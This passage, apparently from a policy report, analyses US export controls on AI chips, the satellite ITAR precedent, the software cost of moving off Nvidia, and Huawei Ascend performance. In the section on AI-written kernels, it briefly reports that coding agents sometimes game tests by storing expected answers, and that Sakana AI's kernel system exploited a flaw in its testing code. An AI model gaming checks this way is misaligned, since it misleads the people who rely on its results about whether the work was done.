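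License waits can be much longer than the average. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications had stalled at BIS, and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Those figures cover every kind of export, so they are only a rough guide to waits for AI chip licenses. The November 2026 rule is too new to have a meaningful average.

Operators can't easily put an idle building to another use. Harithas explains that the newest facilities have dense racks and liquid cooling designed for the latest Nvidia chips. Filling them with older chips wastes most of that investment, and loan payments are due whether or not the racks are full. An operator with an idle building therefore has a strong reason to lease it to an American cloud company that can get chips sooner.

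The November 2026 rule creates a similar incentive. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States from the new license requirement in the five countries if the exporter meets reporting conditions. If a Malaysian company and an American one built data centers on neighboring plots, only the Malaysian one would need a license for its chips. The requirement may therefore lead some buyers to give up owning chips but keep using US technology, as landlords or customers of American cloud companies. This would give Washington leverage over them.

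Operators with Chinese tenants may also lose those customers if they comply. In early 2025, Harithas cited projections that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, would lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027, almost a fifth of the country's expected total. Switching to Chinese chips might not save such a contract. According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia largely because its data centers have the latest US chips.

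Banks increasingly want proof of a US export license before a borrower can draw on a loan to buy advanced chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026), which puts Asia's data center lending boom at $48 billion. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders in late November, though none had been canceled.

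SemiAnalysis's broader count includes $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's work. The total combines permanent cancellations with delays that may end when licenses arrive. It may also overlap with the stalled loans, so adding the two figures could count the same projects twice.

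A large total does not by itself mean that the controls are eroding. Canceling a contract that would have given a Chinese developer restricted chips is what the rule was meant to achieve. Erosion would require operators to fill their empty racks with Chinese hardware. So far, Nanos and colleagues relay reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, which would stay in the US stack if another permitted buyer took them.

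### What governments pay

More control requires more staff time and information systems at BIS. A country cap, for example, works only if the agency knows how much of it remains. CSIS warned that companies unsure whether any quota would be left might apply before they had a firm order, just to hold a place. The official count would then include chips that nobody bought. If the remaining quota could not cover every application, BIS would also have to choose between competing companies, and its choice could decide who won the local market.

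Other governments have to police goods that are legal to own in their countries. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin, with at least 30 days' notice. Enforcing this takes customs officers and investigators, and the main benefit to Malaysia is continued access to American chips. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export system.

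*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk.

Frequent rule changes also burden everyone involved. A company that started work on the 19 requirements in January 2025 had spent money on an abandoned system by May, while one that waited had saved that money. The next time BIS announces a demanding program, companies may reasonably wait again before complying or investing. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that US lawmakers want to put more export controls into the annual defense bill, so further changes are already possible.

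### The drift argument

Harithas worried mainly that countries would accept the Diffusion Rule in public while slowly reducing their dependence on the United States. The rule aimed to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. Governments that had tolerated US controls aimed at China would now see that Washington could use the same powers against them. They would resent the rule partly on principle, because it told them they were not allowed to try to build a leading AI industry, even if they probably wouldn't have succeeded.

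Most observers expected such countries either to seek a place in the top tier or to turn to China. Harithas added a "Third Way", in which a group of them would build a modest compute stack of their own that would not need to match Nvidia's best products. The group could design specialized chips for a narrow set of industrial and commercial tasks, or use RISC-V, an open standard for processor design that anyone can adopt without a license. Harithas conceded that most RISC-V work on AI was at an early stage.

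The Diffusion Rule also gave these countries a reason to favor open models. It controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer published them. Few middle-tier developers could have used this exemption, because they would have had to rent the necessary chips. A cloud company could not know in advance whether its customer would publish the model, so it might refuse the job. Harithas thought a move toward open models that need less compute was more likely, a field where China was already strong.

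Harithas concluded that the partition would last only while three conditions held: complying cost less than switching, other stacks remained too inefficient to be a decent mid-tier alternative, and China's AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected. The same analysis contains the best argument against switching, at least in the short term. Customers of US cloud companies build their software, data and staff training around those services, so each year of use makes leaving more expensive. Whether they eventually switch depends on whether governments invest in alternatives faster than their companies become locked in.

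### How countries have responded

Events since 2025 show how governments respond to the threat of conditional access and to the narrower controls that followed. They do not fully test the argument, because the Diffusion Rule's caps never applied.

Many buyers have accepted US conditions. Malaysia's permit system is one example, and the country also agreed to align itself with US export controls in an October 2025 trade agreement with the United States. Using Chinese chips instead is politically sensitive. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later, after they had drawn attention in Washington.

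The Gulf states negotiated deals with the United States. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centers. In November the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The authorization came six months after the announcement, which suggests that even favored buyers wait. Smaller or poorer countries have less to offer in such negotiations.

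Sovereign computing programs have also spread, but they run mostly on US hardware. India's national AI program subsidizes researchers' and startups' access to more than 38,000 processors, nearly all of them American designs. India also supports the design of RISC-V processors, which is closer to what Harithas had in mind, but these processors do not compete with Nvidia's in large data centers.

The full Third Way, a shared mid-tier stack, has not appeared at commercial scale. US-designed chips still supplied nearly all of the world's AI compute capacity in late 2025. This is weak evidence against Harithas, who expected the change to be slow and predicted that countries would buy all the US chips they could in the meantime. It is better evidence that compliance costs alone have not driven buyers away while the alternatives have been poor or scarce.

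### Making it attractive to stay

The United States can also try to keep buyers by improving what it offers them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that cover everything from chips and data centers to models and applications, and name the countries where they want to sell them. If the government selects a package, the companies can seek federal support such as loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance.

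In the cost model, cheap finance increases the yearly advantage of US compute. A buyer that borrows $1 billion at two percentage points below the market rate saves about $20 million a year, which equals the expected loss from a cut-off in the first case of the worked example. Such financing could matter most in countries where Chinese suppliers also offer cheap loans.

Packages have a drawback for cautious buyers, however. A country that gets its chips, cloud services and models from one American group could lose all of them through one decision in Washington. The order also left export controls in place, so a buyer might receive a subsidized offer from one part of the Commerce Department and then wait for a license from another. Such a buyer might value a promise of quick and predictable licensing more than a cheaper loan.

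### The satellite precedent

Supporters of the drift argument often point to commercial satellites, where strict US controls led European companies to design American parts out of their products.

By 1996, the Commerce Department licensed exports of commercial communications satellites, and US companies regularly launched them on cheap Chinese rockets. That February, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the US company Loral crashed just after takeoff. American engineers helped review the accident, and members of Congress concluded that the engineers' advice could also improve Chinese missiles. Congress therefore moved commercial satellites to the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods, effective March 1999.

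Satellite exports then came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which covered sales to allies as well as rivals. Companies often needed approval even for technical discussions with foreign customers and insurers. A foreign satellite also came under US control if it contained a single ITAR-listed American part, however small. US policy barred such exports to China, so one such part ruled out a Chinese launch.

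Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with satellites it advertised as "ITAR-free". China launched several of them, including Chinasat 6B in 2007. Other European companies also looked for suppliers outside the United States, partly to avoid delays on sales unrelated to China.

How much this cost US manufacturers is still disputed. By one common measure, the US share of world revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from about two-thirds in the late 1990s to about two-fifths in the mid-2000s, and other measures show a steeper fall. In a survey that the Commerce Department and the US Air Force published in 2007, American space companies attributed to the controls roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales and about $50 million a year in compliance costs. If those estimates are right, compliance costs were less than a tenth of the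 total.

But the companies were estimating their own losses and wanted looser rules. Meanwhile, the telecommunications crash after 2000 reduced demand for satellites, a weak euro made European products cheaper for several years, and European governments supported their own manufacturers. Buyers worldwide also ordered only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could shift market shares noticeably. US companies very probably lost some sales because of the controls, but the fall in their market share can't show how many.

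Thales Alenia Space stopped offering its ITAR-free satellites after US authorities determined that some of their American components were covered by ITAR. The company said in 2013 that its US suppliers had misinformed it.

A law signed in January 2013 let the president loosen the controls, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites and their parts back to the Commerce Department's list. For most destinations, foreign manufacturers could now include a modest share of US parts without bringing the whole satellite under US control. The ban on exports to China stayed. The reform reduced the burden on allies, but it came 15 years after the original change, when European suppliers had already gained experience and customers.

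### What carries over to AI chips

The satellite case is good evidence for one part of the drift argument, that buyers will pay to avoid US jurisdiction if a competent supplier offers a product that is not subject to it. They may do so even when they do not want to sell to China. The case also suggests that compliance budgets are a poor measure of the damage, because the largest losses come from customers who never ask for a quote.

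AI chips differ from satellites in ways that should slow any similar shift. Europe already had experienced satellite manufacturers in 1999, and they mainly had to replace certain parts. A company that wants an advanced AI chip free of US control also has to find a factory that does not depend on American machines or software, because of the foreign direct product rule. Satellite operators could buy from France, a US ally, while buyers of AI chips would mostly have to turn to China. They would also have to move their software to the new chips, which was less of a problem for satellite buyers.

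The present controls are also narrower than ITAR, which burdened sales to nearly every foreign customer, including close allies with strong industries of their own. The chip rules mostly leave those allies alone, so the countries best able to build an alternative have less reason to do it. The Diffusion Rule would have moved the chip controls closer to the satellite model by putting conditions on countries such as India, Israel and Switzerland. Its repeal removed that pressure, while the November 2026 rule put new pressure on five countries that would find it much harder to build a replacement.

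## The cost of moving software off Nvidia

A buyer that leaves Nvidia has to move its software as well as replace its chips, and moving the software can make up most of the switching cost in the cost model. The amount of work depends on how the buyer uses the chips. A bank that sends questions to a model hosted by another company may have nothing to change, while a laboratory that trains its own models on thousands of chips may have to rewrite and retest software that took years to build.

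### What ties AI software to a chip

AI software has its own layers, and the lower ones depend most on the chip.

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei Ascend | Work needed to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, programs for single operations | CUDA | Ascend C | Redesign and retune |
| Libraries of ready-made kernels | cuDNN and others | CANN operator library | Write whatever is missing |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL | Replace and retune |
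| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, or MindSpore | Change some code and work around gaps |
| Serving software | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM-Ascend, SGLang | Test and patch |
| Applications | Requests sent over a network | The same | Little or none |

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. To be fast, it has to suit the chip's design, including how much data fits in the small, quick memory beside each processing core. Kernels written in CUDA don't run on Ascend chips, and translating them line by line rarely makes them fast. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) explains that Ascend has separate cores for matrix multiplication and for other arithmetic. Programmers have to divide the work so that neither kind of core has to wait for the other.

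A new model can break an old kernel even on the same chip. One kernel in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program, was written for internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, but those of DeepSeek V4 Pro hold 7,168. Nvidia engineers removed the check that caught the mismatch. According to Shan and colleagues, the program then ran on its default settings but produced invalid text for more than a week.

Most programmers avoid writing their own kernels by using libraries of tuned ones, or compilers that combine several operations into one kernel. Huawei offers fewer of these shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two demanding workloads on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Huawei's software for serving models had no compiler that could generate missing kernels on the spot, so operations outside the library ran one at a time, in a slower mode.

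Code written in a framework is less tied to CUDA. Most AI developers use PyTorch, a Python framework. Their code describes a calculation and leaves the chip-specific details to lower layers of software, so much of it can run on any chip that PyTorch supports. But McMahon, in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, says that PyTorch's developers still test and tune new features on Nvidia hardware first. Heavily optimized code also often calls CUDA kernels directly, and developers have to replace those calls to move it to another company's chips.

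A trained model is easier to move because its weights are just numbers, though engineers may have to convert them to a format the new chip handles well. Applications also usually reach the model through a standard interface. Yu's Ascend server accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so software written for one could use the other.

Staff who know Nvidia's software are harder to replace than its programming interface. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, made it free and let it run on ordinary gaming cards, so students and researchers could learn it cheaply. Nearly two decades of questions and answers about it are now online. McMahon quotes an intern who had worked with Huawei's 910B chip for six months and seldom found solutions to its bugs on the internet. Huawei's support engineers had to solve some of them. That account dates from February 2025, and Huawei's software has improved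 considerably since.

### Huawei's answer to CUDA

Huawei has been developing its own platform, CANN, since at least 2019. CANN includes kernels, a compiler, a communication library and the software that controls the chip. Huawei also built MindSpore, a framework meant to replace PyTorch. Developers who use both have a complete Huawei stack, but they must rewrite their existing PyTorch code.

To avoid that, Huawei wrote an adapter called torch_npu, which connects PyTorch to CANN. A developer can keep most of a program and run its calculations on an Ascend chip. But the adapter isn't part of PyTorch's main code, and PyTorch's automatic tests don't check for compatibility with it, so changes to PyTorch can break it. Huawei joined the foundation that governs PyTorch in October 2023, which gives it a say in technical priorities.

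Huawei has also invested in ONNX, an open file format for trained models. A developer can train a model on Nvidia chips, export it to ONNX and run it on Ascend. McMahon compares ONNX to PDF, which lets people open a document without the program that made it. But some operations don't export cleanly, and ONNX doesn't make training portable.

Where these tools fall short, Huawei has placed engineers with Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help move CUDA training code to CANN, much as Nvidia's engineers once helped scientists adopt CUDA. This works for a few large customers but would be expensive for hundreds of small ones abroad.

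In August 2025 Huawei began to open-source CANN, which let outside programmers read and fix the code. The most important of these programmers have been at DeepSeek. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. DeepSeek had already published an Nvidia version of each library, according to *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 东方财富网.

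The release also covered TileLang, a language for writing kernels at a higher level than CUDA or Ascend C. A programmer describes how to divide a calculation into blocks, and a compiler produces code for the chosen chip. Kernels still need tuning, but developers can reuse much of their design. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the partnership as a trade. DeepSeek can't buy all the compute it needs, and Huawei lacks a leading AI laboratory that could show what its chips can do.

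### Serving models on Chinese chips

Serving a model, also called inference, means running it to answer requests. It is easier to move off Nvidia than training is, because the weights no longer change and engineers can tune the software for one model at a time. If a server fails, others can usually take over its requests.

The delay between a model's release and when it can run on Huawei's Ascend chips has shrunk quickly. When DeepSeek's R1 became popular in January 2025, Huawei and DeepSeek spent the first days of the Lunar New Year holiday setting up and testing more than 3,000 Ascend chips to run it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) records that a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, ran on Ascend and Cambricon chips from the day of its release.

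DeepSeek V4 was a harder test in April 2026 because its new design needed new kernels. Shan and colleagues found that only CUDA and CANN supported it well on the first day, and that DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on Huawei chips from the start. TrendForce also counts Cambricon as a first-day success. But companies often announce "support" when a model merely runs, so Shan and colleagues' narrower list is probably a better guide to what a business could use.

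On V4's first day, AMD's MI355X chip ran the model at one or two tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user, slower than most people read. Within a month, AMD's engineers had raised its throughput more than a hundredfold. Nearly all of the gain came from replacing PyTorch's slow fallback code with kernels written for the chip. Skilled engineers can therefore close a large software gap within weeks if the chip is capable and they focus on one important model.

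Zhipu, the Beijing company also known as Z.ai, adapted its GLM-5 model to seven Chinese chip platforms, according to its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). For Huawei's Ascend chips, its engineers compressed the weights, merged operations into larger kernels and modified two programs used to serve the model. The chipmakers helped with the work, and because Zhipu expected heavy use, it could spread the cost over many customers.

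Yu's study is closer to what an ordinary buyer might face. Yu ran two workloads, one in which a DeepSeek model graded the answers of 20 other models and one that answered questions about images. He needed 12 patches to Huawei's serving software to get them working properly. He also turned off features that would have made the system faster, because they crashed or conflicted with the image model. One bug silently corrupted the output when he split the model into two stages. Under sustained load, chip-level faults sometimes stopped the service and he had to restart it.

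Both workloads eventually ran correctly, and the image model matched or exceeded its reference scores. The study covers one system with older chips and deliberately used difficult combinations of features, but it still shows why first-day support for a famous model doesn't guarantee that other workloads will be easy to run.

DeepSeek's later work addresses part of this problem. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company published DeepInfer, the program behind its large-scale services. In early December it released its production code for Ascend. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), in China's official science newspaper 科技日报, gives DeepSeek's operating figures. With inputs averaging 98,400 tokens, the median wait for the first word of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at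 about 138 tokens per second.

Those figures depend partly on reusing earlier results. DeepSeek had already stored the results for 97.2 percent of the input, so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. The company hasn't published all the software that stores and shares these results across machines, so another operator using the released kernels might not get the same speed.

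This progress matters for the partition even if training stays on Nvidia. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told the newspaper that moving inference to domestic chips could free scarce high-end chips for developing new models. For example, a Chinese company that uses half of its 10,000 Nvidia chips for training and half for serving customers could double its training capacity by moving all its inference to Ascend chips.

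### Training on Chinese chips

Training requires everything that serving does, plus another set of kernels to work backward through the model after each prediction and calculate how each weight should change. Thousands of chips then exchange their results before the next step, so a slow connection delays all of them. A small numerical error can also build up over weeks.

DeepSeek ran into these difficulties in 2025. Chinese officials encouraged it to use Ascend chips after it released R1, but it couldn't complete a successful training run on the chips for its planned R2 model, even with Huawei engineers on site. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* cites the Financial Times for this account. Tom's Hardware lists unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software as the reported causes. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia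 for training and kept Ascend for inference.

Other developers succeeded with narrower tasks. Hugging Face reports that Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips for continued pre-training, in which a developer trains an existing model on additional general data. Baidu's run is good evidence that a domestic cluster can sustain a large job, though continuing from a working model is easier than training one from scratch.

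Zhipu went further and trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend servers with MindSpore, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model*. The evidence that Zhipu also trained GLM-5, its much larger language model, on Ascend is weaker. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* attributes that claim to Reuters, but the three methods that Zhipu's technical report highlights for Chinese chips are all for running the finished model, so they don't establish which chips Zhipu used to train it.

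Accounts also conflict on whether DeepSeek used Ascend chips to train V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had. South China Morning Post wrote that leading Chinese models still relied on US chips for training, and later Chinese reports describe Ascend's role at DeepSeek as mainly inference. According to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), V4's technical report says that DeepSeek had tested its method for spreading the model across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. That test could have caused the confusion.

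By June 2026, a team that included Huawei had post-trained the largest version of V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. Post-training adjusts a model's behavior after it has gained most of its knowledge in pre-training. The team updated all of the model's weights, which requires the backward calculation and heavy communication that inference doesn't require. But pre-training takes far more compute, and Tom's Hardware notes that the announcement included no benchmarks.

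DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources quoted by 东方财富网. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) gives 2027 as the target. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2027 or 2028. A successful V5 would show that one of China's best laboratories can complete pre-training, the hardest step, on domestic chips. The number of failed runs and the months of engineering it took would matter almost as much to anyone hoping to do the same.

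### Can AI write the missing code?

AI systems can now write many of the kernels needed to move software off Nvidia. The work suits them because each kernel is small and easy to check. An agent can write a kernel, compare its output with PyTorch's, measure its speed and try again hundreds of times without an engineer.

AI has rapidly improved at writing kernels for Nvidia chips. KernelBench, a 2025 test, gives a model a PyTorch program to speed up by writing kernels that produce the same result. In the original experiments, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20 percent of tasks. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists much better results for CUDA-L1, a system specialized in writing CUDA code, on tasks that combine several operations.

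| CUDA-L1 on KernelBench | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct kernels | 100% | 96% |
| Correct and faster than PyTorch | 98% | 96% |
| Average speedup over PyTorch | 3.55 times | 6.64 times |

The comparison is with PyTorch's standard mode, which runs operations one by one, not with an expert's best kernel. AMD's hundredfold gain on V4 shows how much room for improvement such fallback code can leave. Averages can also mislead by hiding that most kernels got no faster. If nine kernels show no gain and the tenth runs 50 times faster, the average speedup is 5.9.

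A faster kernel may also do little for the whole model:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of running time the kernel takes, and s is the kernel's speedup. If a kernel accounts for 20 percent of the time and becomes 3.55 times faster, the model runs only about 17 percent faster. *LLM4LLM* therefore puts more weight on tests that insert each kernel into a real model and time the full job.

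Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work, for instance by storing the expected answers in the kernel. In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote CUDA kernels, with reported speedups of 10 to 100 times, and McMahon suggested that similar methods could help Huawei. Sakana soon acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing code. Better tests reduce this problem, but someone still has to design them.

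AI systems find it harder to write kernels for Ascend because there is far less public code to learn from. *AscendCraft* (2026) addresses this by generating kernels in a simpler intermediate language and then translating them into Ascend code, while *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) has several agents improve kernels together. *CANN Bench* (2026) measures agents' kernels against the hardware's limits, a stricter standard than PyTorch's speed. *AscendGYM* (2026) starts with existing kernels from real workloads and measures how much agents improve them at different budgets. A buyer has to make a similar comparison, since a small gain may not be worth the compute needed to find it.

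### Cheaper code and unreliable clusters

If coding agents keep improving, the cost of switching could fall sharply even for buyers without Huawei's help. Yu's 12 patches addressed specific defects with visible symptoms, such as a crash or an array of the wrong size. An agent with access to the machine could plausibly find and fix many such defects. Once someone publishes a fix, later buyers can use it for free. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who expects DeepSeek's release to spare smaller teams from starting from scratch.

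But Nvidia's customers can use the same agents to speed up their CUDA code, so AI could reduce the switching cost while leaving Nvidia's performance advantage intact.

Large training clusters also fail in ways that better kernels can't always prevent. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. On average, that is one interruption per chip in nearly six years. A cluster of the same size with three times the failure rate would stop about once an hour. If each recovery took 20 minutes, that cluster would lose about a third of its time, while Meta's would lose about a ninth.

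An agent can test a kernel on one chip in seconds, but a fault that appears only when thousands of chips run together may take days to reproduce. Renting a 10,000-chip cluster for such tests costs $14.4 million a month at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, while twenty engineers paid $300,000 a year cost $500,000 a month. If a training run goes badly, the wasted chip time can cost far more than the programming that agents would replace.

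Agents can still help by writing software that detects faults, saves progress more often and restarts jobs faster, but they can't speed up a slow link or repair a defective chip. In *Part 2*, the newsletter writer aiproem warns against concluding from V4 that CANN has matched CUDA or that Huawei can replace Nvidia for frontier training. As of December 2026, that warning is still reasonable for pre-training but becoming outdated for serving well-supported models.

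Buyers in third countries mostly need the easier of the two. A Malaysian data center that served only DeepSeek's models could use much of the software that DeepSeek and Huawei have already tested. If it rented chips to customers who brought their own code, each customer would have to move that code off Nvidia, and many would probably prefer a competitor that still had Nvidia chips.

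## How well Chinese AI hardware performs

In the cost model, the yearly advantage of US compute depends largely on how much work the hardware does once the software runs. Training and serving models strain different parts of a chip, so no single score can measure performance on both.

### What makes a chip useful

Arithmetic speed is the number of calculations a chip can do per second. Makers state it in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second. As with TPP, the figure depends on bit length, so a fair comparison uses the same bit length for both chips.

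Memory capacity limits how large a model the chips can hold and how many users they can serve at once, since every open conversation takes up space. In Yu's Ascend study, described earlier, each chip had about 59 gigabytes (GB) of usable memory. The image model filled 36 GB of it, which left 23 GB for users' requests and working data.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the processor, matters most in one of the two stages of serving. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. It does many calculations with each piece of data it fetches, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second stage, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory again at each step. The limit is then roughly:

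steps per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per step

If a chip has to read 40 GB at each step, a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second (TB/s) allows 100 steps a second and 1.6 TB/s allows 40, no matter how fast the chip does arithmetic. Each step can produce one token for every user in a batch, so operators want enough memory to serve many users together.

Training depends most on arithmetic speed, fast links between chips and reliability, because thousands of chips have to work in sync. Serving a model also requires fast links when the model is too large for a few chips. Performance per dollar and per watt determine the cost of both.

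### The chips side by side

The table gives the makers' own figures, without sparsity. Link speeds count both directions.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Bandwidth | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 PFLOPS | None | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
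| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 PFLOPS | None | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2 PFLOPS | None | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

Huawei sells two versions of its 2026 chip, with the same processor but different memory. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, assigns the 950PR to prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT to decode and training. The research group Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses a cheaper memory than HBM, which lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

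US laboratories can buy Nvidia's B300, which on paper has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's 950DT at 4 bits, 4.5 times at 8 bits, and twice the memory bandwidth. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, raises memory bandwidth to 22 TB/s. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind and will stay that far behind until at least 2030.

The gap is much smaller for the chips that China may buy with a US license. The H200 has twice the 950DT's arithmetic speed but only 20 percent more bandwidth, so it would help a Chinese laboratory more with training than with decode. In early 2026, however, Geopolitical Monitor described H200 sales as effectively stalled despite the looser license policy. The H20, which Nvidia slowed to meet earlier US limits, has the same bandwidth as the 950DT but less than a third of its arithmetic speed.

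Huawei's announced figures also differ from what it now lists for sale. Its product page for the Atlas 950, a cabinet of 64 950DTs, lists 96 GB of memory per chip, a third less than Xu announced. The cabinet's total speed works out to 0.92 PFLOPS per chip at 8 bits and 0.49 at 16 bits. The older 910C reaches 0.78 at 16 bits, so the new chip is slower at a format that developers still use widely in training. One reason is that Huawei cut the chip's processor area by about 40 percent. Epoch AI thinks it did so because smaller pieces of silicon are less likely to contain a defect.

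Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, reports that Huawei has moved the planned release of its next generation of AI chips up by nine months, and Thompson (2026), in *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*, gives early 2027 for the Ascend 960DT. According to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, the 960PR will also have twice the expected 4-bit speed. If that means twice the 4 PFLOPS in Xu's speech, the chip would reach 8 PFLOPS, which Huawei had planned for late 2028. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag would then be somewhat too long for 4-bit arithmetic, though Rubin would still be more than four times as fast.

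### What tests show

A chip's specifications are upper limits on its performance. On paper, the 910C has 79 percent of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's older H100, but Geopolitical Monitor estimates that it delivers only about 40 percent of the H100's performance.

The most detailed published results come from Huawei itself. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 on a large system of Ascend 910C chips. Each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second in prefill and produced 1,943 tokens per second in decode, with users waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. They report that the 910C handled more tokens per second, relative to its theoretical arithmetic speed, than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. This is good evidence that a skilled team can keep Ascend chips busy, but it doesn't show that they do more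 work than Nvidia's per chip or per watt.

Serving each user faster reduced each chip's total output. When Zuo and colleagues cut the allowed wait to 15 milliseconds per token, which gives each user about 67 tokens per second instead of 20, output per chip fell by 72 percent to 538 tokens per second.

In December 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax announced that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens per second per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which it said matched rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). MiniMax kept part of the data on solid-state drives to get around the limited HBM. But the comparison used different models on the two chips, and a smaller or better-designed model can make a slower chip look fast. How much it means to match the GB300 also depends on the software the Nvidia system runs. Epoch AI cites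 a test in which one GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites Morgan Stanley data showing that Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 can each produce 50 to 150 percent more tokens per second than the H20. A Chinese company with access to either chip therefore has little technical reason to want an H20. The data don't show how the two chips compare with the B300.

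Large training jobs expose other problems. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes training on clusters of 4,096 Ascend devices. The model's many very short operations led the chips to enter a power-saving mode during training, which slowed them badly. The programs that monitored the cluster's health could also slow it down. Engineers fixed these faults by adjusting the firmware, but the chips' specifications would not have revealed them.

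### CloudMatrix 384 against GB200 NVL72

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Xu has said that only such large systems can overcome the limits of Chinese chipmaking (Yicai Global, *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*). Other Chinese companies have followed, including Sugon and Lenovo, which showed similar machines in July 2026 (China Daily, *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power*, 2026).

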